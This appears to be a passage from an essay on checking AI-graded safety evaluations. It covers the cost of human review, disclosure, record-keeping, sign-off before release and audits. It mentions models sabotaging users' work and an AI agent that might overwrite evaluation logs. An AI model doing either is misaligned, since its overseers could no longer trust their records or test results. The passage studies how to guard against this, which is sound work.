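By a rough estimate, human checking can fit into a release schedule if the team is selective. Suppose the grader from the earlier example, which flags 80 of 2,000 transcripts, quotes the worrying passage in each. Checking a quotation in context might take ten minutes, so the 80 flags would take about 13 hours. An unflagged transcript has no quoted passage, so someone has to read all of it, which takes about an hour for 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words). Reading a random 200 of the unflagged transcripts would take 200 hours, so five people could do all the checking in just over a week. Reading all 2,000 transcripts in full would take them ten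 weeks.

The team can do some of this work before the new model is ready. It can compare the grader's labels with human labels on an older model's transcripts, and run the analysis script on made-up data with a known answer. It should still label some of the new model's transcripts by hand, because a grader that works on one model may be less accurate on the next.

A large developer can easily spare five people for a week, but a small non-profit would struggle to. The non-profit may have to make a narrower claim, such as reporting that it found 21 cases of sabotage without estimating how many it missed.

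### Disclosure and records

Most disclosure rules began with concerns about AI writing, which matters less in a system card than AI grading does. The third version of the European Commission's guidelines is more useful here because it extends transparency to AI that researchers use to screen for bad practices, such as plagiarism, and recommends that people supervise it. An AI grader that looks for sabotage does a similar job, so a system card should disclose its use too.

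A system card could name the models that wrote the tests, graded them and analysed the results, and describe how each is related to the model under test. It could also give the number of transcripts that people labelled and how often the grader agreed with those labels. Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 helped debug its own evaluations is a good precedent, since no university or journal required it.

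Publishing everything would be a mistake, because developers may end up training future models on the test scenarios, and some transcripts may contain instructions for causing harm. A developer can publish its methods and the grader's error rates, and show the scenarios only to an outside evaluator. The Commission's advice not to upload unpublished work without assurances about its reuse is especially important for test scenarios, because a test may stop working once a developer has trained a model on it.

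A team testing a commercial model can't follow Oxford's preference for open models, but it can choose an open grader and archive a copy. It should also keep the full transcripts, the grader's instructions and scores, the human labels and the exact version of the code.

University rules on research records mostly assume that the person keeping the records is honest. A safety team also has to consider whether an AI agent could change them. An agent that repairs the logging software may be able to overwrite old logs, by accident or on purpose, so the team should keep a copy that the agent can't modify.

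Confidentiality affects who may see the records but is no reason to delete them. Even within METR, most staff can't see an unreleased model's outputs. A developer could keep a sealed copy for an outside reviewer to open if someone later questions the result.

### Accountability

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* requires human scientists to oversee the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions from the scientific community and the public. The first two duties apply to safety work without much change. The third is difficult when the evidence is confidential. An outsider can ask how a developer treated transcripts that its grader failed to score, but the developer doesn't have to reply.

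The usual penalties also come too late. A university may take months to decide whether a researcher was reckless, and a journal can retract a paper only after publishing it. By then, millions of people may have used a model that its developer released relying on the mistaken result.

Accountability in safety work therefore has to take effect before release. Someone with the power to delay the release should sign the safety claim and state which evidence they examined personally. If the signatory lacks that power, the signature is useful only for assigning blame afterward. Ideally, the signatory shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the release date, since that responsibility gives them a reason to accept weak evidence.

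The same article leaves the duty to monitor, audit and evaluate research agents to future work. Safety teams can't wait for that work, because an estimate of how often a model misbehaves is incomplete without the grader's error rate.

### Would human steps hold safety work back?

People who want to automate safety research can object that any step reserved for humans will become a bottleneck. Suppose people must do a share *h* of the work, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than they could. The overall speed-up is

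1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people do a fifth of the work and AI is ten times faster at the rest, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. If only 5% of capabilities research were reserved for people, the same AI would make it about 6.9 times faster, with a limit of 20-fold, and safety research would fall further behind every year.

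Recent growth in mathematics papers suggests that AI speeds up some fields more than others. Nee and colleagues found that arXiv's mathematics archive listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, up 33.5% on the same months of 2025 and 11.9% more than they expected from trends in other fields. Their analysis doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. But the timing fits their suggestion that AI use becomes routine once models are good enough and there are reliable ways to check the output.

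If they are right, human steps may not be the main reason safety research falls behind. Capabilities researchers can often check an idea by seeing whether a benchmark score goes up, but many safety questions have no such score, and removing people from the work wouldn't supply one. Better tests with known answers would help more, as in the experiment where Claude agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour that people had already learned to measure.

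Capabilities research has human steps too. By Anthropic's own ratings, AI did none of the company's research without human involvement in August 2026. Not every human step delays a project. For example, people can label an older model's transcripts while engineers train the new one.

Another objection is that AI checkers may be better than people. The experiments with planted errors don't settle this, but AI could well prove more accurate at grading transcripts. If so, a rule that only people may grade would make safety evaluations worse as well as slower.

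This is a good argument against human-only grading, but the grader still needs an independent check. Someone has to test whether the AI is more accurate by giving people and the AI the same transcripts with known answers. If the AI is more accurate, it should do most of the grading, and people can concentrate on the cases where graders disagree.

A developer can measure how well a grader spots sabotage in a transcript, but not how well an AI makes the final judgment of whether 2,000 transcripts are enough evidence to release a new model. Nobody has a set of release decisions with known answers to test it against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about this kind of task, where convincing but mistaken work is hard to detect. People may be bad at it too, but a person who makes the decision can at least explain it to others and can lose the authority to make later release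 decisions.

### Checks that could fill the gap

Several devices could do some of what universities and journals do for other research. Only two of them test AI-produced evidence directly.

| Device | What it can reveal | Does it test AI-produced evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled sample | A grader that is too lenient or too strict | Yes |
| Independent grader | Errors specific to one model or developer | Yes, but it misses errors that both graders share |
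| Retained logs | Nothing until someone examines them | No, but they let others test it |
| Named sign-off | A claim that nobody is willing to defend | Only if the signatory has to check it |
| Embedded evaluator | Selective reporting and unreviewed code | Only with enough access and time |
| Safety case | Gaps in the argument | Only if it treats the grader's accuracy as a claim that needs evidence |
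| Outside audit | Departures from a set standard | Only if the standard covers AI-written code and AI grading |

A safety case is useful because it can expose hidden assumptions. For example, a developer might claim that its model rarely sabotages users' work, based on an estimate that it did so in about 1% of test runs. That estimate assumes that the grader catches 85% of sabotage and that the software recorded every run. If the safety case states these assumptions, a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind the 85%. But a developer can also leave them out and go straight from the 1% to the conclusion, or have AI write a safety case that sounds more thorough than it is.

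Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic plans to admit, are well placed to deal with confidentiality and short deadlines because they can see unreleased material while there is still time to act on it. They could rerun an analysis, read unflagged transcripts or ask which parts of the code no person has reviewed. Their value depends on whether they can publish unwelcome findings, since the company controls their access and could withdraw it.

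An outside evaluation is an audit only if the evaluator has a standard to check against, access to the evidence and the freedom to report a failure. METR has said that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations that were carried out under a non-disclosure agreement and didn't provide meaningful oversight.

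A law could guarantee all three and still leave AI-produced evidence unchecked. If the standard only requires a company to follow its own testing procedure, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the grader on every transcript without finding out whether the grader works. The law or the standard would have to require auditors to test the grader against human labels and examine the code that turns its scores into results. METR aims to design evaluation protocols that governments, companies and other outside groups can use, and a shared protocol for testing graders would fit that aim.

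Developers can publish a comparison with human labels before a law requires it. An outside evaluator should choose the transcripts, because a company that chose them could leave out the difficult ones. The people labelling the transcripts shouldn't see the grader's scores until they have finished.
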